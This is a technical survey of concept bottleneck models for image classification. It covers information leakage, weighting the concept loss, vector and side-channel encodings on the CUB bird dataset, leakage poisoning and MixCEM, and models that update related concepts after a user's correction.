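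Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty, so the head can't use it. Suppose an X-ray is blurred, and the encoder gives both "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space" a probability of 0.45. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%, so the patient should probably be referred. A hard model rounds both values to 0 and predicts "don't refer", whereas a soft head that adds the probabilities gets 0.9 and predicts "refer".

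*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of the uncertainty lost in rounding by using Monte Carlo dropout. The method runs the encoder many times with different units switched off at random, rounds the concept values in each run, and averages the results. On two datasets with ambiguous or overlapping concepts, this was more accurate than rounding once. On the datasets with useless labels, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the averaging did not reintroduce the leakage.

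Rounding also rules out ordinary joint training. A small change in a probability almost never changes the rounded value, so the loss on the answer gives the encoder no useful gradient. This is why researchers usually train the parts of a hard model separately.

If a soft model is more accurate than a hard one, the cause may be useful uncertainty, leakage or both. Comparing the soft model with the best head trained on the true concept labels is a partial test. Uncertainty about a concept can't help more than knowing the concept, so a soft model that clearly beats this head must be using leaked information. If the soft model falls between the hard model and this head, the comparison can't identify the cause, and the builder needs the leakage scores or the shuffling test.

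Mahinpei and colleagues suggest investigating why probabilities predict the answer better than binary values before trying to close the gap. A large gap may mean that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or too coarse. A domain expert who looks at the examples where the probability and binary models differ may be able to split a concept into more informative ones, such as "small bone spur" and "large bone spur".

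### Finding a range for λ

In joint training, the encoder leaks when doing so reduces the answer loss by more than it increases the weighted concept loss. In the referral example, raising the spur probability from 0.1 to 0.4 for knees with only a narrowed joint space increases the concept loss from 0.105 to 0.511, a difference of 0.405 before rounding. Suppose this reduces the answer loss by 0.1. The change then lowers the total loss if λ × 0.405 < 0.1, where λ is the weight on the concept loss, so λ must be below about 0.25. Above that value, the cleaner encoding has the lower total loss.

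For logits, the threshold can be much higher. Moving a logit from −9 to −5 costs only 0.0066, so for the same gain of 0.1 the leak remains worthwhile until λ reaches about 15. This helps explain why Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage less in logit models. (The gain of 0.1 is invented, and a real encoder faces many such trade-offs at once.)

In experiments, leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concept loss, increased, and then levelled off above 0. Raising λ further did not help and eventually did harm. On the majority task, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On the solid shapes, leakage in soft models rose again to well above its minimum. When λ is this high, the concept loss dominates, and the model may never learn to predict the answer properly.

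A builder can find the useful range with a search:

1. Train models at widely spaced values, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with several runs at each.
2. For each run, record concept accuracy, task accuracy, CTL and ICL, and the accuracy after correcting some of the concepts and all of them.
3. Discard values at which some runs fail to learn the answer.
4. Among the rest, choose a value from the flat stretch where leakage is lowest.

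Koh and colleagues chose λ using only task and concept accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two solid-shape models in the table. The per-concept leakage scores are also worth keeping, because Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can differ between the concepts of one model. An interface could warn users before they correct a concept with a high score.

If labels are missing or the head is too simple, the flat stretch may still have a lot of leakage, and changing λ won't fix it. Otherwise, a builder who needs corrections to work reliably can start with a hard model and move to a soft one if discarding uncertainty lowers accuracy too much.

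### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Rounding limits how much information the encoder can pass to the head. Another approach keeps continuous values and trains them to contain only information about the concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training does not enforce this, because the concept loss rewards values that predict the concept but does not penalize them for carrying other information.

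The values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 show the gap between these two requirements. They predict "bone spur" perfectly, and they also reveal the referral. To close the gap, the value zⱼ for concept j should satisfy

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows whether the concept is present learns nothing more about the image from zⱼ. The answer is then safe too. Everything zⱼ contains comes from the image, so a value that reveals nothing more about the image can't reveal anything more about the answer.

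Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a penalty that pushes this quantity towards 0. For yes-or-no concepts, it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a number μⱼ(x) for each concept and adds random noise with variance σ² to get zⱼ. The noise makes very small differences between images unreadable.
2. As in an ordinary joint model, one loss rewards predicting the concept from zⱼ and another rewards predicting the answer from all the values.
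3. Each concept has two fixed targets, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".
4. The penalty measures how far the distribution of zⱼ for this image is from a distribution with the same noise centred on the correct target. With equal noise, this distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is (μⱼ(x) − target)² / (2σ²).
5. Training minimises the sum of the three terms, with a weight on the concept loss and another on the penalty.

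The average penalty is never smaller than I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), so reducing it puts a ceiling on the extra information.

In the referral example, the probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 become logits of −2.20 and −0.41, both with a target of −3. With σ² = 1, their penalties are 0.80²/2 ≈ 0.32 and 2.59²/2 ≈ 3.4, so the knee with the value 0.4, which reveals its narrowed joint space, is penalised about ten times as heavily. If both logits reach −3 and the logit for a spur reaches +3, only noise distinguishes knees with the same true label. The CTL for "bone spur" then falls from 0.616 to 0, and the head has to get the rest of its information from "narrowed joint space".

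The ordinary concept loss has no minimum at a finite logit. For an absent concept, it keeps falling as the logit goes from −3 to −5 to −9, so images without the concept can get different logits that all count as correct. The penalty pulls these logits back together.

Fixed targets also simplify corrections. To mark a spur as present, the user's interface sets the value to +3, the training target for knees with spurs, so Koh and colleagues' percentile method is unnecessary.

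The penalty can't remove all the extra information when the image leaves it unclear whether the concept is present. If images like this one show a spur with probability p, the value with the lowest average penalty is 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, so a probability of 0.2 gives −1.8. The encoding then behaves like a rescaled probability. It keeps the uncertainty that rounding discards, but that uncertainty may be related to the answer, so a builder should still measure leakage after training.

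*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty on I(x; c), all the information that the concept layer carries about the image. This includes information about the concepts themselves, so too strong a penalty would erase the concepts along with the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues' version penalises only the information that remains once the concept is known. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports higher task accuracy and much less leakage across six types of model and three image datasets. The evidence on leakage is limited because it relies on the OIS and the related Niche Impurity Score, and Parisini and colleagues found that both give high readings for hard models.

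When important concepts have no labels, a minimal encoding, like a binary one, removes information that the head could have used. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independent model with little leakage classified the species correctly in 47.6% of the photographs, compared with 73.3% for a model with a large side channel.

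## Vector encodings and side channels on birds with missing labels

The usual test case for missing labels is a reduced version of CUB that keeps 22 of the 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created it in 2025 by randomly selecting seven of the dataset's 28 attribute groups: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. The omitted groups include wing colour and body size, so two species that differ only in those have identical labels.

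An ordinary bottleneck model becomes much less accurate when labels are removed. A soft model with joint training classified 71.0% of the birds correctly with all 112 attributes and 56.5% with 22, while an end-to-end model scored about 71%. Vector encodings and side channels close this gap by letting unlabelled information reach the head, but researchers disagree about the drawbacks.

### Two vectors for each concept

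In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) replaced the single number for each concept with a vector, which had 16 numbers in their bird experiments. Their Concept Embedding Model (CEM) introduced the common design of mixing a "present" vector c⁺ and an "absent" vector c⁻ into p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. Two small layers per concept compute these vectors from an image network's features, and a scoring function shared by all the concepts computes the probability p from the two vectors. A linear head receives all the mixed vectors.

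The model is trained jointly, but the concept loss applies only to p. The vectors can therefore carry any other information that helps the head, as long as p is right.

Take two species that share all 22 labels, including a long bill, but differ in wing colour. Suppose the encoder wrongly gives "long bill" a probability of 0.1 for a photograph of each. (The vectors are invented.)

| Photograph | c⁺ | c⁻ | Mix at p = 0.1 | After a person marks the bill as long |
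|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-winged species | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.7, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Pale-winged species | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.7, −1) | (2, −1) |

In each vector, the left-hand number depends on the bill and the right-hand number on wing colour. The correction changes the bill number from −0.7 to 2 and leaves the wing number unchanged, so the head can still distinguish the species. A soft model has only one number for "long bill", so setting it to 1 would erase any information it carried about wing colour.

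During training, the model also replaces each predicted probability with the true label at random, a quarter of the time. After a replacement, the loss on the answer adjusts only the vector that matches the true label, which is the vector a correct intervention will select later. Without these replacements during training, correct interventions had much less effect on the trained model.

On CUB with all 112 attributes, the CEM reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a soft model and 73.4% for an end-to-end one. Each pass through the training data took less than 10% longer than for an ordinary bottleneck model. Lengthening the vectors beyond about 8 to 16 numbers made little difference.

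### Side channels in hybrid and residual models

A hybrid model gives the head one probability per concept and a block of unlabelled numbers, which the encoder can use for any information that helps predict the answer. In a residual model, the head first computes answer scores from the concepts, and a separate classifier then adds scores it computes from the image features. The best-known residual model builds on the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which finds concept directions in a trained network and trains a sparse linear head on them.

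Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these designs on both versions of CUB:

| Model | Accuracy with 112 attributes | Accuracy with 22 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Soft, joint training | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% |
| Post-hoc | 69.0% | 48.9% |
| Post-hoc with residual | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% |

Every model that lets unlabelled information through stays within a few points of its full accuracy, so accuracy is weak evidence of whether the concepts matter. The residual post-hoc model reached 70.7% accuracy even though its concept predictions were poor, with an average AUC of 0.617.

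Correcting a model's concepts is a better test, and hybrid models did badly on it in 2022 because their accuracy hardly changed. A joint loss doesn't push the head to rely on the concept values when the side channel supplies the same information. If a species' score is 0.5 times "long bill" plus 3 times some unlabelled number, correcting "long bill" can move the score by at most 0.5. Training hybrid models with random interventions didn't close the gap to the CEM.

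An appendix to *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) reports a test of how well a hybrid model and a CEM encode attributes they weren't trained on. The team trained both models with 28 of the 112 attributes, and both were about 77% accurate. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the other 84 attributes from the full input to each model's head. The classifiers were 94.3% accurate for the CEM and 91.8% for the hybrid, which the team counts in favour of the CEM's interpretability.

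The figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" would score about 90%. The result can also be read as a weakness, because if vectors named after 28 attributes help to predict 84 others, they contain a good deal of information besides those 28 attributes.

### What the vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues take the less welcome reading. Their leakage scores subtract the information in true concept values from the information in learned ones, which doesn't work for vectors, because estimates of mutual information shift with the number of dimensions. They therefore drop the subtraction and compare CEMs with one another. With vᵢ for the mixed vector of concept i, they average two quantities:

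- I(vᵢ; y) / H(y), the share of the information about the answer that a concept's vector holds
- I(vᵢ; cⱼ) / H(cⱼ), the share of the information about a different concept j that it holds

Models whose vectors held more information about the answer had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy was not associated with task accuracy. The team concludes that CEMs succeed largely because of leakage. Consistent with this, removing most of the labels barely lowers a CEM's accuracy on CUB.

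More supervision did not reduce leakage in the CEMs' vectors. In soft and logit models, a higher concept weight λ reduces leakage, at least up to a point. In CEMs, raising λ and the rate of random interventions made each vector more predictive of its own concept, as intended, but also of the other concepts. Meanwhile, the leakage scores of the predicted probabilities fell. A builder who checked only the probabilities would think leakage was falling, even though it was rising in the vectors, which the head receives.

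The measure has no baseline, so some of the increase on data with related concepts, such as CUB, may be harmless. If two attributes usually occur together, even the true label for one contains information about the other. A vector that gets better at representing one attribute will therefore also contain more information about the other.

Parisini and colleagues also found that correcting a concept can improve the answer even if the head makes no use of that concept. Suppose a photograph shows a long bill, and the encoder puts strong clues to the species into c⁺ and weak ones into c⁻. A user who marks the bill as long selects c⁺, and its stronger clues improve the answer. The team calls this alignment leakage, and measures it as how much more information about the answer there is in the vectors that match the true labels than in those that don't. The score was clearly above zero on CUB and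 on the majority-of-three task, especially with a high λ and frequent random interventions, but they did not find the effect on their other three datasets.

So a good intervention curve, where accuracy climbs as a person corrects more concepts, does not rule out leakage, although a bad curve is strong evidence of it. Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs that lost no accuracy under full correction and still had severe leakage.

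A 2022 experiment supports the same conclusion. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately set concepts to wrong values, a few errors reduced a CEM's accuracy only slightly, while the accuracy of soft and hard models fell quickly. They present this as robustness to users' mistakes and suggest that the "incorrect" vectors still carry information about the species. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a model that stays accurate when given false statements about a bird's bill is not relying much on those statements.

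### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-designed the CEM, published a defence of leakage at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. He accepts that leakage can ruin corrections and argues that one kind of it, benign leakage, does not. His definition splits the encoding of each concept into a concept part c̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

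- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). For someone who knows the true concepts, the residuals are as informative about the answer as the whole image.
- Localization: I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". For someone who knows everything else the head receives, the concept part adds as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

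Sufficiency here is a property of the residuals, which can be sufficient even when the concept labels are not. If two equally common species share all 22 labels, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two species a bird is. A residual that records wing colour supplies that bit.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the joint loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y),

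where g(x | c) is the encoder's output after training has set every concept to its true value. In a hybrid model, this means overwriting the 22 probabilities with 0s and 1s, keeping the unlabelled numbers, running the head a second time and penalising wrong answers. The extra pass through the head made CEM training about 10% slower.

The proof that this produces sufficiency is short. After the overwriting, the head receives the true concepts c and the residuals R. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

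H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

The data fix H(y | c), so the loss can only fall if I(y; R | c) rises, and I(y; R | c) can't exceed I(y; x | c). In the two-species example, the loss is 1 bit when the residual is empty and 0 when it records wing colour.

The loss would also be 0 if the residual recorded the species. The head could then ignore all 22 concepts, and corrections would have no effect. Such a residual satisfies sufficiency but violates localization, so the proof does not rule out the failure that most worries critics of side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that localization is hard to train for directly. He relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions first. If the head receives correct concept values during training, using them should be easier than extracting the same information from the image again.

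Some evidence supports this. He applied the loss to an ordinary network with no concept loss, choosing 22 units near its output and overwriting them with the true labels during training. Corrections then improved the answers, and the units came to predict the attributes assigned to them with an average AUC of 0.81. But the argument seems to depend on having enough data. On SUN, a collection of photographs of 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 images of each, he also had to switch off 75% of the side channel's units at random during training, to stop the channel from memorising the images and to push the head towards the concepts.

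### The hybrid model with 500 unlabelled numbers

For his main comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers on the cut-down CUB, using the new loss. He compared it with a low-leakage independent model:

| | Hybrid with the new loss | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid predicts the concepts about as well as the independent model and identifies the species correctly far more often. Correcting its concepts also improves its accuracy. After several corrections, it is more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so its side channel must contain useful information that the 22 labels lack.

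To find out whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the independent model, he compared the weights of their heads. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each head and counted how many appeared on both lists. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, far more than the roughly 0.05 expected if the hybrid's five were picked at random from its 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not a statistically significant difference. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

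It shows that the head ranks the concepts sensibly, but not that the concepts decide the answer. For example, five concepts with a weight of 2 each can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 side-channel values of 1 with a weight of 0.1 each add 50, and none of them would make the top five. The accuracies also give a lower bound on the side channel's influence. The two models have almost equally good concepts but differ by 25.7 points in accuracy, so they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Debot and Marra's check, which fixes the unlabelled numbers at their training averages, would measure that influence directly.

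### Where the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Parisini and colleagues measure what information the encodings contain, while Espinosa Zarlenga measures the model's accuracy, its response to corrections and its weights. Both sets of results can be right, because a vector can contain a lot of information about the species and still respond well to corrections.

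They do disagree about what a good intervention curve means. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to corrections as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues deny that this test works for CEMs, and they offer a concrete mechanism, alignment leakage, which they found on CUB. Neither side has measured I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ), which would settle the question for a given model. Parisini and colleagues have the better argument, at least for vectors. Their case is weaker for hybrid models, because a correction there always inserts the same 0 or 1 and can't select a more informative vector.

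They also disagree about what to do when a builder can't get the missing labels. Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers that advice impractical. The cut-down CUB is a poorer test of this question than it seems. Given the true values of the same 22 attributes, Parisini and colleagues' neural head scored 83.6%, well above the end-to-end model's 71.4%, so the missing labels can't be the main reason the independent model scores only 47.6%.

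Most of the shortfall must come from mistakes in predicting the 22 attributes, though the model's simpler, linear head may account for some of it. If each prediction were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, all 22 would be right for only 0.97²² ≈ 51% of the photographs. When a few are wrong, a head with 22 attributes has far fewer others to rely on than one with 112.

The side channel may therefore give the head information about wing colour, as in the theory of benign leakage, or extra information about the bill, which the concepts already describe. Either would raise accuracy before corrections, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. If a user can reliably answer seven questions about each bird, one per group of attributes, a plain bottleneck model with a good head might reach about 84% accuracy without a side channel. The side channel adds about 26 points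 if nobody will answer them.

### What a person can reconstruct

Someone who inspects an independent model with a linear head can reproduce its answer exactly from the concept values and the weights. With a hybrid model, they can work out what each concept contributed and how much the unlabelled numbers added in total, but not what those numbers stand for. They can therefore see how much of a score is unexplained. For example, a species might get 3 points from its bill and breast and 5 from the unlabelled numbers.

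When a concept is encoded as a vector, a user can't see how much of its effect comes from the concept itself and how much from other information in the vector. Suppose the head's weights for the dark-winged species are 1 for the bill number and 2 for the wing number. After the correction, "long bill" adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 to that species' score for the dark-winged bird, and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for the pale-winged one. The screen shows "long bill" with a value of 1 in both cases. A user would naturally conclude that a long bill counts strongly for the species in one photograph and not at all in the other, when the wings account for the entire difference.

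Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, whether it leaks or not. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. The independent model can't do the first, because some of the reasons aren't on its list of concepts, and it is often wrong as a result. But its concept values do fully explain its answer, which may be what matters to an auditor. He is right, though, that a partial explanation of a model that is right 73% of the time may be more useful than a full explanation of one that is right 48% of the time.

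This favours hybrid models over CEMs for builders who need the extra accuracy. The two have similar accuracy, and the new loss makes hybrids respond to corrections. Hybrids also keep the unlabelled information in one place, where a builder can measure it or switch it off. But the loss trains the model only for full correction, and Verghese and colleagues found that partial corrections can make such models' answers worse.

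### Leakage poisoning

Correcting a concept deliberately leaves the side channel unchanged, but this can cause errors when the image is unlike the training data. Suppose noise in a photograph of the dark-winged bird changes its wing number from 1 to −6. A person can still see the long bill and marks it as present. The head then receives (2, −6), and the concept contributes 2 × 1 − 6 × 2 = −10 to the right species instead of 4, so the model rules that species out even though the person's correction was accurate.

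Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this problem leakage poisoning. They added salt-and-pepper noise to the test images, which turns random pixel values fully dark or fully bright. After they corrected every concept, CEMs were much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. Soft bottleneck models were equally accurate on both, because a full correction replaces the head's entire input with the same 0s and 1s in both cases.

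The team also proposes a useful minimum standard: the full model should be at least as accurate as a separate network that receives only the concepts the user has corrected, not the image. If the full model is less accurate, the information it takes from the image is making its predictions worse overall. The separate network takes little compute to train. The team randomly replaces a quarter of the true concept values with 0.5 during training, so one network can handle any selection of corrections.

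### How MixCEM limits the damage

The team's remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model or MixCEM, builds each vector from two pieces. One is a global vector, which is the same for every image, and the other is a residual vector computed from the image. The model adds them as follows:

vector = global vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual vector.

H(p), the entropy of the predicted concept in bits, is 1 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when the prediction is confident. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so the formula shrinks the residual where the residual is most likely to be misleading.

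Suppose the global "present" vector for "long bill" is (2, 0) and the head's weights are still 1 and 2. On a clear photograph, the residual is (0, 1) and p is 0.99, so the multiplier is about 0.92. If a person confirms the bill, the head receives (2, 0.92), and the contribution is 3.84. On the noisy photograph, the residual is (0, −6) and p is 0.6, so the multiplier falls to 0.03. After the same confirmation, the head receives about (2, −0.17), and the contribution is 1.65. The model has lost the information about the wings, but the correction now works in the right direction.

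Three features of the training support this:

- A "prior loss" penalises wrong answers when the head receives only the global vectors that match the true labels. The head can't meet this demand by ignoring the concepts, because it has nothing else to go on. This makes it stricter than the loss for benign leakage, which leaves the residuals in place.
- Training drops residuals at random. In use, the model averages its answer over 50 such random selections.
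- After training, the team recalibrates the concept probabilities on validation data, since an overconfident encoder would let residuals through when it shouldn't.

On clean photographs from the cut-down CUB, MixCEM was as accurate as the CEM, at 74.5%. With noise in up to 5% of the pixel values and no corrections, MixCEM scored 29.7% and the CEM 24.1%. MixCEM was more robust to the noise, but it still lost more than half its accuracy.

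MixCEM's advantage grew as more concepts were corrected. On a set of animal photographs with labels for only 9 of 85 attributes, its accuracy under noise was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it was up to about 20 percentage points ahead once a person had corrected every concept. MixCEM also stayed near or above the team's minimum standard on most tasks, and no other model that handles missing labels did so consistently. It fell short on CIFAR-10, whose concept labels come from another model, and briefly on CelebA. The team attributes both to noisy concept labels.

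Training was moderately slower with all 112 bird attributes, taking 50 seconds per pass through the training data instead of the CEM's 30. With 22 attributes, there was no real difference. Builders who can't run a search for the best settings can start with the team's defaults: a weight of 1 for both the concept loss and the prior loss, vectors of 16 numbers, random interventions a quarter of the time and a 50% chance of dropping each residual.

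MixCEM's protection depends on the encoder giving probabilities closer to 0.5 when its predictions are unreliable. If the noisy photograph had produced p = 0.99 instead of 0.6, the multiplier would have been 0.92 and the contribution about −9, nearly as bad as before. Recalibration only partly addresses this, because the validation images resemble the training images. Corrections can't help either if the image is too degraded for the expert to make out the bill. Even when corrections help, MixCEM doesn't always regain its clean-image accuracy, because shrinking a residual also removes any correct information it held about the missing attributes.

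## Correcting one concept and updating the others

A birdwatcher looks at a photograph taken in poor light and marks the wing as black. Dark plumage is now more likely too, but most concept-based models leave their value for "dark plumage" unchanged. They predict each concept separately from the image, which amounts to assuming that

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(c_k | x).

The assumption does no harm when the image makes every concept certain. But suppose the bird in the dim photograph is equally likely to be black all over or pale all over. Each concept then has a probability of 0.5, and the model gives a probability of 0.25 to a black-winged bird with pale plumage, which never occurs. After the correction, the probability of "dark plumage" should rise to 1, but it stays at 0.5. The birdwatcher has to correct it separately, along with every other concept that the black wing makes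 likely.

### Predicting the concepts in a chain

Havasi and colleagues built an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order. Each concept has a small network that takes the image features and the values of all earlier concepts as input. To classify a photograph, the model samples a value for the first concept, then one for the second given the first, and so on. It repeats this 200 times and averages the head's predictions.

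A correction automatically affects the later concepts, because they take it as input. Updating the earlier ones requires weighting the samples. Suppose "dark plumage" comes before "black wing" and has a probability of 0.5. A black wing has a probability of 0.9 if the plumage is dark and 0.1 if it isn't. When a person marks the wing as black, the model does the following:

1. It draws "dark plumage" as before, so about 100 of the 200 samples have dark plumage.
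2. It sets "black wing" to 1 in every sample.
3. It weights each sample by the probability that a black wing had in that sample, either 0.9 or 0.1.
4. The dark samples now have a total weight of 90 out of 100, so the probability of dark plumage rises to 0.9.

If someone makes several unexpected corrections, a few samples can end up with nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

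On CUB, the autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary hard model. Its task accuracy was 81.7%, compared with the hard model's 79.5%. Havasi and colleagues also report a large advantage over soft models, but that comparison is less fair because their independent soft model had 60 passes through the training data, while the hard model had 150. The soft model got all the concepts right for only 48.1% of the photographs, even though its encoder trains on the same objective as the hard model's.

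### A joint normal distribution for the logits

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) replaced the chain with a single distribution over all the concepts. For each image, the encoder predicts a normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance matrix describing how the logits vary together. The model draws sets of logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities and uses those to draw binary concept values for the head. A smooth approximation of the binary draws lets the encoder and head train jointly, which ordinary rounding prevents.

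When a person corrects concept 1, the standard formulas for a normal distribution give the new mean and variance of concept 2's logit:

new mean = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁)

new variance = Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁² / Σ₁₁

Here μ is a predicted mean, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the variances, Σ₂₁ is the covariance and η₁ is the corrected logit. Suppose both means are 0, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. Setting the logit for "black wing" to 2 moves the mean for "dark plumage" to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and reduces its variance to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The probability of dark plumage rises from 0.5 to about 0.82.

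The size of the update depends on which logit is used for "present". Koh and colleagues' percentile method can lower the logit of a concept that a person has just confirmed, which would also lower the logits of related concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logit that makes the person's answer most probable within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For a single correction, that logit is at the edge of the region, 2.58 standard deviations from the prediction. In the example, the corrected logit is therefore 2.58 and the new mean for "dark plumage" is 2.06.

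This always moves related concepts in the right direction, but the size of the move doesn't depend on how surprising the correction is. If the variances are the same, confirming that a wing is black shifts the logit for "dark plumage" by the same amount whether the model had predicted black with 99% or 50% probability.

The covariance matrix can be different for every image or the same for all of them. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend a different matrix for each image by default because it was usually more accurate. A shared matrix lets a builder inspect all the learned correlations before anyone uses the model. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the method to a side channel by including unlabelled variables in the covariance, so correcting a concept also updates those variables.

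### Reweighting hidden classes

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, explains the relations between concepts through hidden classes, each representing a typical combination of concepts. In photographs of people, earrings and necklaces often appear together because both are common among people who have dressed up. Among dressed-up people alone, knowing that someone wears earrings might not help predict whether they wear a necklace.

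The model predicts a probability πₖ for each hidden class k, and a probability pₖⱼ for each concept j within that class. The concepts are independent within a class but related overall. When a concept is corrected, the model multiplies each class's probability by the probability of the corrected value within that class, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose "black bird" and "pale bird" are two equally likely hidden classes. (The numbers are invented, and real hidden classes have no names.)

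| Hidden class | Black wing | Dark plumage | Class probability before | After marking the wing as black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bird | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pale bird | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The probability of dark plumage rises from 0.525 to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. If "black bird" had started at 0.99, the same correction would have raised it only from 0.942 to 0.949. Unlike the stochastic model's update, this one is exact for the model's distribution, and it changes the other concepts' probabilities little when the answer was already likely.

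Training starts by grouping the images by their concept labels alone, because random starting values can work poorly with many classes. An additional loss trains the head on true concept values, which it receives once a person has corrected every concept.

### What each correction gains

The paper compares the latent-class model with hard and stochastic models on CUB and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. Corrections start with the most uncertain concept. The CIFAR rows show accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections.

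| | Hard | Stochastic | Latent-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, before corrections | 67.3% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| CUB, after five corrections | 76.8% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 81.9% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 45.2% | 48.5% | 51.0% |

CUB exaggerates the benefit of updating the other concepts after a correction. Its voted labels form only 200 possible lists of concepts, so a few answers can identify the right list and fill in the rest. The latent-class model, which has 200 hidden classes, learns these lists well. It gives a bird's complete list of 112 values a geometric-mean probability of about 30%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the stochastic model. Birds of the same species vary more in real photographs than the voted labels show, so five corrections would probably achieve less.

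On CIFAR-10, most of the latent-class model's advantage over the stochastic model comes from the additional head loss. The latent-class model scores 84.5% to the stochastic model's 84.0% when all the models have this loss, and 82.7% to 83.0% when none do. The "true" concept values in both CIFAR datasets come from CLIP, a vision-language model, so these experiments don't measure how well the models would use people's answers.

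Adding hidden classes to Concept Embedding Models raised their average accuracy over all corrections on CUB from 87.5% to 99.3%. Neither version was trained with random interventions, which would have helped the one without hidden classes.

### When most labels are missing

The latent-class model can train with missing labels by leaving them out of the concept loss. In one test, the builders removed 97% of the concept labels at random. All the models compared, including the Label-free CBM, used features from CLIP, and corrections were made in random order.

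| Labels kept | Model | CIFAR-10, before | After 50 corrections | CIFAR-100, before | After 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Latent-class | 87.7% | 89.9% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| All | Hard | 86.8% | 89.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| All | Label-free | 86.7% | 77.8% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| 3% | Latent-class | 87.9% | 87.5% | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| 3% | Hard | 87.4% | 88.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| 3% | Label-free | 84.8% | 75.4% | 62.3% | 59.5% |

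Corrections make the label-free model worse in every row, which fits the evidence that its continuous scores leak information about the answer. If nobody will correct the concepts, the label-free model is still the most accurate for CIFAR-100 when labels are scarce. With 3% of the labels, the hard model overtakes the latent-class model on CIFAR-10 after 50 corrections, perhaps because that is too few labels to learn reliably which concepts occur together.

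The stochastic model was also competitive in a separate test with 70% of the labels missing. On CUB, it classified 67.3% of the birds correctly before corrections, compared with 65.6% for the latent-class model, though the latent-class model had the higher average over all corrections.

### Computing cost

The autoregressive model is slow because it draws the concepts one after another. Havasi and colleagues measured 83 seconds per pass through the bird training data, compared with 51 for a hard model, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that it took 15 times as long to evaluate the test set. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' own model took no longer than a hard one before any concepts were corrected.

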